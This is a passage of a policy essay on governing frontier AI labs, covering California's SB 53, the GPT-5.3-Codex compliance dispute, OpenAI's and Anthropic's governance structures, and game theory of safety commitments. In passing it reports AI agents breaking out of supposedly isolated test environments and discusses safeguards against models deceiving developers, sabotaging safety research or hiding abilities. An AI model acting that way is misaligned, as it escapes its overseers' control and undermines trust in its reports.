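| Internal use | Framework must cover it | Framework must cover it | Probably covered, but open to dispute |

The case for stopping at compliance is serious, but it does not rule out a general duty of reasonable care. The American Enterprise Institute argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. A legislature that had fixed the required tests in 2024 would probably have chosen poor ones for 2026. This is a reason to keep technical details out of a statute, but courts could apply a duty of care to new facts, as they do in other fields.

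### Whether an official can stop a lab

No official can use SB 53 or the RAISE Act to order a company to halt a training run or an internal use of a model. SB 53 provides for a fine after a court case. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required companies to maintain a "kill switch" that could fully shut a model down, but even that duty concerned the company's own ability to stop. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares nine frameworks, found no such provision in the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan.

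The EU has more power, but mainly over the market. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, or to reduce a serious systemic risk. The last kind of request might affect how a lab uses a model internally, but only if the Act covers that use, which a Californian lab could contest.

American officials have tried to stop a lab's tests without such a power. In August, after the Hugging Face attack, a coalition of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI. The Iowa Attorney General (2026), part of the coalition, faulted the company for failing to confirm that its supposedly isolated test environment was isolated. According to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the states demanded that OpenAI stop the testing activities that led to the attack until it had met certain conditions.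 Such a letter threatens legal action but does not compel a company to stop. Alabama then opened an investigation under its consumer protection law, which legislators wrote for ordinary commerce.

A court order is the closest thing to an official means of stopping a lab, and California is seeking one against OpenAI under the state's older general laws. A judge could act only after the state had gathered evidence and argued its case. That may be quick enough to change a lab's practices for the following year, but it is too slow to stop an experiment that is going wrong over a weekend.

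### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The first public dispute under SB 53 began about five weeks after the law took effect. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) describes it as the most capable agentic coding model at the time. Sam Altman said it was the first model to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's frontier safety framework.

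The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and therefore the law. The group argued that a "high" cyber rating required special safeguards against misalignment, such as a model deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI, the group said, appeared to have released the model without them.

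OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report published with the model. Its tests and the judgement of internal experts indicated that the model lacked such autonomy, but OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this ability and was relying on proxies.

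The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that the company should have clarified any ambiguous rule before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel at the advocacy group Encode, said the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

SB 53 excuses a misleading statement about compliance if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. OpenAI could rely on that exception. The duty to comply with the framework has no such exception, so if a court decided that the framework required safeguards for every "high" cyber model, OpenAI's sincere belief to the contrary would not be a defence. If the court accepted OpenAI's reading, the case would depend on the quality of its autonomy tests, for which the Act sets no standard.

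On the public evidence, OpenAI's position is weaker on procedure than on substance. Its reading may be what the drafters intended, but the company wrote the rule and then interpreted it in a document released with the product. The attorney general's office told Fortune it was committed to enforcing the law but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No public enforcement action over the release appears to have followed, so nobody outside the company has settled what the framework required.

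### The first year and the incentive to promise less

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, presents SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later policy. Under the law, companies design and disclose their own safety practices, and government bodies are supposed to verify their claims. A year after the law passed, important choices about how to carry it out were still open, including which companies it should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency.

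Ziosi and co-authors conclude that the law is a critical first step but should not be the last. They say California needs stronger arrangements for evaluating models, enough information about serious incidents, and a response to the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research. The pool of experts is small. One of the writers now works for the Office of Emergency Services and another for Anthropic, while Dean Ball, who was on the study's advisory group, now works for OpenAI.

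The Act does little to support the "verify" half of the approach. The Office of Emergency Services receives reports and must review those on incidents, but the Act gives it no right to inspect a lab or test a model. Phillips-Robins and Singer add that neither California's law nor New York's explains how officials should analyse the reports they receive. An earlier draft of SB 53 would at least have let the attorney general update key definitions by regulation. FPF's *California's SB 53* explains that the final version instead has the Department of Technology make recommendations to the legislature.

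A duty to comply with their own safety frameworks also gives labs' legal advisers a reason to prefer vague ones. Suppose one lab promises to stop training any model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon, and another promises to "consider appropriate measures". If both keep training such a model, the state can fine only the first lab. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, described the law's minimum requirement as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice".

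Evidence that this has happened is suggestive at best. KQED reported in July that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades nine leading AI companies, had found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development as they approached certain danger points. Either the incentive or competition could explain this, and the finding does not distinguish between them. OpenAI's narrow reading of its framework in the Codex dispute fits the incentive more closely, since a legal penalty depended on the interpretation, but a company might have read its policy the same way to avoid embarrassment.

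Other pressures discourage labs from weakening their commitments. SB 53 requires a lab to justify material changes publicly, and a lab that signed the EU Code would have trouble defending to EU regulators a policy it had gutted to reduce its legal risk in California. Accidents can also prompt revisions. Constantin reports that OpenAI began rewriting its safety rules because of its agents' breakout. A fair test of whether SB 53 leads labs to weaken their commitments would compare the wording before and after the law took effect, and check whether the cuts fall mainly in passages that a California court could enforce. An adequacy duty would reduce the problem directly, because a lab could no longer lower its legal risk by promising less.

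### Federal attempts to override state law

Congress can override, or pre-empt, state laws, and SB 53 states that it does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. In 2025 Congress considered and dropped a ten-year ban on state AI legislation. That December, President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones. A leaked draft of the order named SB 53 as an example of a burdensome law, but the published version did not. The order also asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard. Phillips-Robins and Singer think the administration can do little to block state laws like SB 53 without Congress, because the commission probably lacks the authority to override them.

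They also argued in February that New York had weakened the case for pre-emption by copying California, since developers faced nearly the same rules in both states. Illinois has since complicated that argument by requiring outside audits. The state laws still differ only modestly, and a company that meets the strictest will satisfy most of the others.

Two federal drafts in 2026 would override state laws but offered very different provisions in return. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that House members Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed a three-year pre-emption in June, and that a safety group complained the plan did too little about advanced AI. The draft would also write existing federal programmes into law, according to Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). In September,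 Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would override state laws but impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

The Senate version would add an adequacy duty and a power to stop, both of which the state laws lack. But if the power covered only releases, a lab could keep training a blocked model and using it internally. The duty of care might still apply to that conduct, depending on how Congress defined it. A law that pre-empted the state laws without imposing comparable duties would remove the main American rules written for frontier developers, including the requirement that they follow their own frameworks.

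Smith expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast the November elections. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, two days before the new Congress begins its term.

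## Company structures meant to protect the mission

In an ordinary American corporation, shareholders elect the directors, who appoint the chief executive. Shareholders who want more profit can replace directors who stand in the way. OpenAI and Anthropic each tried to prevent this by creating a mission guardian, a person or body within the company with the power to put the company's stated mission above investors' returns. Both describe that mission as making advanced AI benefit humanity. These structures are also private ordering, but they have more legal force than a published safety policy because a court can enforce a charter.

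### Three legal forms

A nonprofit corporation has no shareholders. Its directors owe their duties to its charitable purposes and often choose their own successors. If they betray those purposes, usually only another director or the state attorney general can sue. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, notes that Delaware, where OpenAI incorporated its nonprofit, does not let donors sue to enforce directors' duties. Directors may also need the attorney general's agreement to give up control of a valuable business, which makes the nonprofit form hard to abandon.

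A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. Shareholders elect the directors unless the charter provides otherwise. Only shareholders can sue over how directors strike this balance, and in Delaware they must hold at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth. Under the business judgment rule, courts do not second-guess decisions that directors made with care and without a conflict of interest, so a board can give safety a great deal of weight or very little. The directors and a majority of the voting shares can normally amend the charter.

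In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic acknowledges that this form allows directors to consider the public but does not make them directly accountable to it. Anthropic responded by creating a mission trust, whose trustees hold a special class of shares that lets them elect directors. An ordinary trust has beneficiaries, such as the founder's grandchildren, who can sue a trustee for misusing the money. A trust set up for a purpose has no beneficiaries, so someone else must have the right to enforce it. Anthropic's legal advisers have said the company and groups of long-standing, sufficiently large stockholders can sue the trustees. The Harvard chapter calls this odd because stockholders might sue trustees who hurt the company but would be unlikely to sue trustees who allowed a dangerous and profitable plan.

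### OpenAI's capped-profit company and the 2023 crisis

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations. Its founders came to believe they could not compete without far more capital, and in 2019 they created a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control. Employees moved to the new company and received equity. Investors accepted a cap on their profits of up to 100 times their investment, which OpenAI advised them to view "in the spirit of a donation".

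The cap was generous. At the maximum multiple, Microsoft could have made $1.3 trillion on its $13 billion investment before the cap took effect. The board's legal power constrained investors more. The nonprofit's directors controlled the whole organisation and had no duty to maximise profit, and shareholders could not vote them out.

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board used its power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Fried and Reiter (2026) report in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that 700 of the company's 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them all. Altman returned four days after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

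People still disagree about why OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that an independent review found that the cause was a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about AI safety. Helen Toner, who voted for the dismissal as a director, said the goal was to make OpenAI better able to achieve its mission. Both accounts could be true, since a board that does not trust what its chief executive tells it will struggle to oversee anything, including safety.

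### The amoral drift argument

The Harvard chapter explains the board's defeat with the theory of amoral drift, which Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales first applied to companies with publicly traded shares. Suppose a company earns less than it could because it avoids polluting. A bidder who plans to pollute offers shareholders a high price. Many of them dislike pollution, but each knows that their own few shares will not decide the outcome, so they sell. Directors who foresee this and want to keep control start polluting before any bidder appears. Hart and Zingales suggested taking power away from shareholders, for example by giving founders extra votes or creating a board like a charity's.

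OpenAI and Anthropic did much the same, but the chapter argues that they were guarding against the wrong people. A frontier lab depends on a few highly skilled researchers and huge amounts of computing power. A young company cannot pay for all of that in cash, so it pays partly in equity, which changes what its staff and suppliers want. An employee paid only a salary, or a supplier waiting for its invoices to be paid, usually prefers a cautious company that will survive, while someone whose shares might increase tenfold has a reason to favour bigger risks.

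Research teams and cloud providers, which the chapter calls "superstakeholders", also have more leverage than ordinary investors, who can vote or sell their shares. A research team can quit, and a cloud provider can withdraw its servers. Taking votes away from shareholders does not weaken superstakeholders, because their leverage comes from what the company would lose without them.

The events of November 2023 fit this theory in that the pressure came from staff and from Microsoft. OpenAI's employees had had few chances to sell their shares, and after Altman's dismissal some outside investors considered valuing the company's equity at zero. A share sale that closed in February 2024 valued OpenAI at $80 billion, nearly three times its valuation a year earlier. Altman had told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" without Microsoft's servers.

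It is harder to show that profit was the motive, and the chapter presents this explanation as speculation. Employees who expected the company to collapse had good reason to protest even if they owned no shares, and many may have trusted Altman more than the board. Comparing employees who had a lot of unsold equity with those who had little could help test the explanation, but nine in ten joined the threat, so there would be few exceptions to study. If the review was right about the board's reasons, it is also unclear whether the board's defeat was a setback for safety.

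The crisis shows that a legal right to dismiss the chief executive is of little use when the staff and the main supplier are ready to leave with him. According to the chapter, a public benefit corporation would probably have done no better.

The chapter considers changing how labs pay people. A lab could grant staff more shares if it met safety targets over three years, but someone would have to measure safety, and a researcher whose work caused harm ten years later would already have collected the reward. A lab could also borrow from socially minded lenders, on terms that became costly if it abandoned its mission, and use the money to pay staff and suppliers in cash. According to the chapter, there are probably too few such lenders. It concludes that a society that takes the dangers of AI seriously should not leave them to private ordering.

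### Guardians who do too much

Fried and Reiter think mission guardians may act rashly, harming investors and the mission at once, which they call "double trouble". They add this to the usual criticism that guardians will give in to commercial pressure. Guardians choose their own successors, investors usually cannot remove them, and nobody can design a bonus that rewards them for benefiting humanity.

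Their main evidence is the case of Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream company. When the consumer-goods company Unilever bought it in 2000, Unilever kept control of operations and finances but agreed that an independent board, which would choose its own members, could override it to protect the brand's "social mission". For about two decades the two sides settled their disputes in private. In July 2021, the board announced over Unilever's objections that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel.

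After Ben & Jerry's directors announced that they wanted to end an Israeli company's sales of the ice cream, several US states sold their Unilever securities, opponents organised boycotts, an activist investor intervened, and the directors and Unilever fought in court. Unilever's chief executive resigned, and Fried and Reiter put the loss in Unilever's market value at billions of dollars, far more than Ben & Jerry's was worth. The announcement also led Unilever to override the directors in 2022 and give the Israeli company everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream in perpetuity.

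Fried and Reiter interpret the OpenAI crisis the same way. The board's dismissal of Altman nearly wiped out the investors. Altman came back, and researchers with a reputation for caring about safety, including Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, eventually left to start competing companies. OpenAI may well have become less safe as a result, though nobody can observe what would have happened if the board had done nothing.

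Two cases are limited evidence, and the arrangement at Ben & Jerry's lasted two decades before it broke down. (Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes.) The cases also support the amoral drift argument about as well as they support Fried and Reiter. Unilever could reverse the directors' decision because it ran the business, and Altman could return because the staff and Microsoft wanted him back. In both companies the guardians could start a dispute but lacked the power to win it. That could equally be a reason to give guardians less power, as Fried and Reiter suggest, or to give them control over something the company cannot do without.

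Older mission-controlled companies offer little guidance. A foundation controls the drug maker Novo Nordisk and a trust controls the chocolate maker Hershey, but Fried and Reiter point out that both missions align closely with investors' interests. Bosch and Patagonia have mission owners but no outside investors. Companies that need billions of dollars from outside investors have only recently begun to experiment with guardians whose missions may require giving up large profits.

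### OpenAI's 2025 restructuring

In October 2025, after about a year of negotiation with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI replaced the capped-profit company with a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%.

The Foundation holds 26%, so the other shareholders could together outvote it in any ordinary shareholder vote. Its control depends on separate rights to appoint and remove every director of OpenAI Group and to veto major transactions. The attorneys general also attached safety conditions, among them one requiring directors to ignore investors' interests on safety and security matters. Investors still have no way to remove the guardians, so Fried and Reiter conclude that a repeat of 2023 remains possible.

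A less visible failure may be more likely, in which the directors let profit take priority over the mission. The Foundation has appointed all but one of its directors to the company's board, so they are largely overseeing themselves. The Harvard chapter cites research on foundation-owned companies suggesting that some separation between the foundation's directors and the company's managers helps keep profit from taking over. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that for directors who serve on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The Foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion at the restructuring, so the charity also has a large financial interest in the company's growth.

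Elon Musk, an early donor who now owns a rival lab, sued in 2024 to enforce the original mission, alleging that Altman and OpenAI had betrayed it by working with Microsoft to make money from the technology. The verdict in May 2026 did not end the new arrangement, and the Foundation still controlled the company in November. Since donors cannot enforce directors' duties under Delaware law, the attorneys general remain the outsiders best placed to hold the Foundation to its purpose.

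The same officials could also agree to loosen the terms. A commentator told Fortune (2026) in June that he would not be surprised if OpenAI went back to them for changes, should the structure make it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price. The restructuring is therefore well protected against investors acting alone, but its protection against the company itself depends on the resolve of two elected or appointed officials.

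### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation since 2021 and later added the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust has places for five trustees with no financial stake in the company. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees, and the trustees now choose new ones, for renewable one-year terms. The Trust's power grew in stages. An earlier charter would have given it three of five board seats, and by October 2026 it had the right to fill four of seven.

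A right to appoint most of a board's directors does not guarantee a majority if seats are left vacant. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) pointed out on 7 October that one of the Trust's four seats was vacant after a director resigned in May. The Trust's appointees therefore held three of the six occupied seats, and the charter at that time let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tie. The trustees could have solved this problem by filling the vacancy.

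The trustees influence Anthropic mainly by picking directors. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the company must notify the Trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, but the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. In October the four trustees were a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls the Trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That seems fair, although picking directors may require judgement about people more than technical knowledge.

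*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by Anthropic's legal advisers for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, says the original design let a large enough supermajority of stockholders override the trustees. The required share would grow over time as the technology became more powerful. Fried and Reiter call this a "kill switch" because investors could use it to end the Trust and remove the directors it had appointed. They approve of it because trustees who know they can lose their positions are less likely to act rashly. But it also meant the Trust was not entrenched against the investors it was supposed to restrain. Outsiders could not judge how serious this weakness was, because the trust agreement was not public and they did not know the required percentage.

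### Anthropic after the public offering

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, and trading began on 19 November. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single new Class F share for a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders. That share carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of the three directors the Trust does not choose. The Class A shares sold to the public together carry the other 49.9%. Class N shares, which Amazon and Google hold, normally carry no votes, and employees received Class E shares, which carry votes only on limited matters.

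Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that the founders' control can end because the Class F share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the founders' company for 90 days. If most of them cannot agree on how to vote, the share's votes are divided in the same proportion as those of the Class A holders. The Trust's share has no expiry date.

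The Trust can still be overridden, but the power to do so appears to have changed hands. Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders overrule the Trust if the employees join them. Outside investors have less power than before. Even if every Class A holder voted together, they would have less than half of the general vote, so they could not form a supermajority without the founders. Stokel-Walker adds that changing the structure requires substantial agreement among several parties.

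This arrangement protects the Trust better against investors but leaves it more exposed to insiders. The founders include the chief executive and the president, whom the board is supposed to oversee. The Harvard chapter raises concerns about employees, who now have a formal vote in addition to their power to leave. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity, which weakens the profit motive but not other reasons for pressing ahead, such as a sincere belief that the world is safer with Anthropic in the lead.

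Some of Anthropic's suppliers now own nonvoting shares in the company. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports that seven technology companies bought $26 billion of Class N shares alongside the offering, and that five of them already sold Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. The suppliers' contracts govern when Anthropic can draw on promised financing and what happens if it does not pay its rent. Zinner found no sign that any supplier had used its contractual rights to pressure the company, but these rights are the kind of leverage the amoral drift argument predicts.

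The offering also weakens one step in that argument, the chapter's assumption that labs pay in equity because they have little else. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from its share sales, so it could now pay more of its staff and suppliers in cash. But about $70.7 billion of the company's commitments fall due within a year, which will limit how long the money lasts.

None of these arrangements specifies who would decide whether to release a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement that the board make such decisions. Anthropic's safety policy gives the board and the Trust a say in some of them, but the company can rewrite that policy. The structure entrenches how directors are chosen but lets them decide how involved to be.

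### What corporate law already demands

The legal scholar Stavros Gadinis argues in *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* (2026) that corporate law already governs AI through corporate form, directors' duty of oversight and securities disclosure. Corporate form determines who has authority over safety decisions, and owners can often change that form. Musk's xAI was a public benefit corporation in Nevada for about a year before it became an ordinary company.

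Delaware's duty of oversight requires directors to maintain a system for monitoring the risks most critical to the business. The law treats directors who do not even try as disloyal to the company. In the leading case, *Marchand v. Barnhill*, the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose board had no system for monitoring food safety before a deadly listeria outbreak.

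Gadinis expects directors of AI companies to learn from consumer lawsuits which risks are critical. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for addictive designs that had harmed a teenager, and awarded $4.2 million against Meta and $1.8 million against YouTube. After a verdict like that, a board can hardly treat similar harm as an ordinary business risk. A pending suit against OpenAI, *Raine*, alleges that the company refused its safety team more testing time to launch before a competitor. A working oversight system should bring such warnings to the directors.

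The duty concerns whether directors pay attention. If a lab's board receives a monthly report on agents that have escaped from tests, discusses it seriously and votes to continue the tests, it has probably met the duty, even if continuing is a terrible idea. A board that never requested such a report may be in breach even if the tests are safe. Shareholders usually bring these suits on the company's behalf, so harm to outsiders matters mainly when it costs the company money.

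Securities disclosure rules require publicly traded companies to be truthful about what matters to investors. Anthropic took on all of these duties when it listed, and its filing warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The company may keep building its models after giving this warning. Vague claims carry little legal risk. For example, courts have treated Tesla's claim that its technology was "superhuman" as sales talk. They are stricter about claims that someone can check. One court let a case against General Motors and its self-driving car unit, Cruise, go forward over the claim that humans were "out of the loop", when remote operators had been stepping in every four to five miles.

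A company can therefore reduce its exposure by saying less. According to Gadinis, Meta's discussion of AI as a risk factor in 2025 was one sentence. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the US securities regulator require companies to report AI incidents that are material, meaning important to investors. It also proposes reversing changes from 2012 that let large private companies avoid public reporting. Under such rules, a lab might have to disclose an event like the Hugging Face attack promptly. But an incident that endangered many people without threatening the share price could still go unreported, because the test would be its importance to investors.

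These rules are meant to keep managers honest and attentive towards the company and its owners, so they do not define a safe decision. Judges who apply them avoid deciding whether a business plan was wise, and they have no agreed measure of AI risk to apply. Gadinis writes that a company which has met all three demands "has not been told which way to walk". In his view, companies set that direction themselves through internal rules, some of which legislators later copy.

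In June 2025, OpenAI's system flagged the account of a user in Canada for planning gun violence, and a safety team urged managers to alert the authorities. Gadinis reports that the company's leaders closed the account but did not alert the authorities, because the case did not meet their internal threshold of a "credible and imminent" threat. The user later carried out the Tumbler Ridge shooting of February 2026. OpenAI had chosen that threshold itself, and its directors would have met their duty of oversight with any threshold they had reviewed carefully.

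## Why voluntary safety commitments weaken under competition

A company that sets its own safety threshold can also change it, and it has most reason to do so when keeping the threshold would hurt its business. Competition makes that harm greater, because a lab that delays a model for safety reasons may lose customers, staff and research time to rivals that do not delay.

A commitment is credible if others have good reason to expect whoever made it to keep it, even when that means giving something up. A builder who agrees to pay $500 for every day a house is late has made a credible commitment to finish on time. Without such a penalty, the builder's promise is credible only if their reputation is worth more to them than the extra days. Economists use simple games to work out when people will keep such promises.

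### Two labs and a costly safeguard

Suppose labs A and B each have an expensive safeguard, such as a month of extra testing before staff may use a new model. Each decides whether to keep or drop it without knowing what the other will do. The payoffs below are illustrative and include everything a lab cares about, from profit to safety. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B keeps | B drops |
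|---|---|---|
| A keeps | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A drops | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If lab B keeps its safeguard, lab A gets a payoff of 3 by keeping its own and 4 by dropping it. If B drops its safeguard, A gets 0 by keeping its own and 1 by dropping it. A does better by dropping its safeguard whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So both drop their safeguards and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both kept them. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to keep the safeguards does not change it, because each lab would gain by breaking the promise.

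A large enough penalty changes A's incentive to drop its safeguard. Suppose a lab that drops its safeguard must pay a penalty *f*. If B keeps its safeguard, A gets 3 by keeping its own and 4 − *f* by dropping it. If B drops its safeguard, A gets 0 by keeping and 1 − *f* by dropping. Keeping is better in both cases when *f* is greater than 1. If outsiders catch only one violation in four, the penalty must be greater than 4 to have the same effect.

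Repeated competition can sustain a safeguard without any outside penalty, because a lab that drops a safeguard for one release may see its rival do the same for the next. Suppose each lab keeps its safeguard until the other drops one, then drops its own for good, and let *d* be the probability that there is another round. Keeping the safeguard is worth 3/(1 − *d*) in total, while dropping it now is worth 4 + *d*/(1 − *d*), so keeping it is at least as good whenever *d* is 1/3 or more. But each lab must be able to see what the other is doing, which is difficult with internal testing. A lab that thinks the next model could bring a permanent lead also has little reason to worry about later rounds.

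The lone keeper's payoff can be as low as 0 because even customers who want a safer product often don't pay more for it. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) explains that buyers cannot tell a carefully tested system from a careless one with the same marketing, so they discount everyone's claims. Investors have the same difficulty. In a 2026 survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners that the paper cites, 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good.

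### When assurance is enough

Now suppose the labs care more about avoiding a shared disaster, or gain less from getting ahead. If both keep the safeguard, each gets 4, and a lab that drops it alone gets only 3.

| | B keeps | B drops |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A drops | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A should now keep its commitment if B keeps its own, and drop it if B drops. Game theorists call this an assurance game. If A believes B will keep with probability *p*, keeping is worth 4*p* and dropping is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), so A should keep when *p* is above one half. If A is that confident in B, it has reason to keep even without the threat of a penalty.

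That confidence is harder to reach when there are more labs. Suppose A has four rivals, and if any of them drops its safeguard, the labs that keep theirs get a payoff of 0. If each rival is 80% likely to keep its safeguard, independently of the others, the chance that all four do is about 41%, so A should drop its own.

Even here, a lab's promise to keep its safeguard is weak evidence that it will. A lab that plans to drop its safeguard gets 3 if its rival keeps its own and 1 if the rival drops it, so it has a reason to make the promise anyway. Each lab therefore needs some way to check what the others are doing.

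### What the labs said in 2026

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", urging Washington to support an international framework that could slow AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that signatories from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta said no lab could risk slowing down alone. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive called for slower gains in capability so that work on preventing risks could keep up (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him the same day. Rosenbacke and colleagues read these statements as an admission that AI is advancing too quickly and that no company can fix this by itself.

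Axios used the name of the first game, but the statement fits both, because the only lab to keep its commitment gets 0 in each. The games differ in what a lab would do if its rivals slowed down. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes a June essay in which Anthropic wrote that if other developers near the frontier paused in a way that outsiders could verify, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause". A lab in a prisoner's dilemma would keep going even if its rivals paused. Taken at face value, the labs' statements suggest an assurance game.

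There are reasons not to take voluntary safety commitments at face value. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed to slow it, and a leader loses less than its rivals if everyone slows down together. In its October filing for a public offering, as Mowshowitz reads it, the company told investors that it will not slow down alone and that it will lose to its rivals unless its AI learns to improve itself. A company that believes this will be strongly tempted to keep going while others wait. Amodei also thinks that democracies can slow down only as far as their lead over China allows, so for him the most important player may be China, which has made no promise.

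A penalty above 1 makes keeping the safeguard the better choice in both games, whatever the rival does, while assurance works only in the second. Policymakers can therefore choose a penalty without knowing which game the labs are in.

### How well companies have kept their promises

In 2023 the Biden White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from AI companies, including promises to test models before release and to protect their weights from theft. Sixteen companies eventually signed. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored each company's public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven scored zero.

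A zero in that study means the researchers found no public evidence, so a company with excellent security and a secretive culture would score badly. The scores also cannot separate what a company did because of its promise from what it would have done anyway. They do show that, for many of these commitments, nobody outside the company could tell whether it had kept its word, which is the condition under which promises fail in both games.

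At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frontier safety frameworks, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that twelve had done so by March 2025, and noted that others, such as IBM and Samsung, had published similar documents. Of the twelve policies, eight set conditions for halting a model's deployment, seven set conditions for halting its development, and all included a process for updating the policy itself.

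METR counted the policies companies had published but did not test whether companies followed them. Publishing a policy was also the easiest Seoul promise to keep and to check. A better test of the theory would look at promises that were hard to keep while a rival was ahead, but labs have faced few such cases in public.

### Clauses about rivals

Some labs wrote competition into their frameworks early. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, allowed it to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. The second version, in October 2024, was much broader. According to GovAI, a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic added that if it did so, it would invest heavily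 in persuading the US government to act.

OpenAI adopted a similar clause in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. If another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI could adjust its own requirements after confirming that the risks had changed and publicly announcing the adjustment. Google DeepMind warned in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones.

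These clauses are reasonable in an assurance game, where the best response is to match a rival. But they also allow one careless lab to release all the others from their promises. The company that wants to be released decides whether a rival's safeguards are "equivalent" or "comparable", usually without having seen them. Requiring an independent body to decide this would make the clauses much harder to abuse.

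### Anthropic's pause commitment

Under its original policy, Anthropic promised that if a model reached a certain level of capability, it would have a matching set of safeguards in place, called an AI Safety Level. Anthropic wrote in the 2023 text, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, that this system implicitly required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its progress outpaced its ability to comply. In the October 2024 version, it restated the promise as a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

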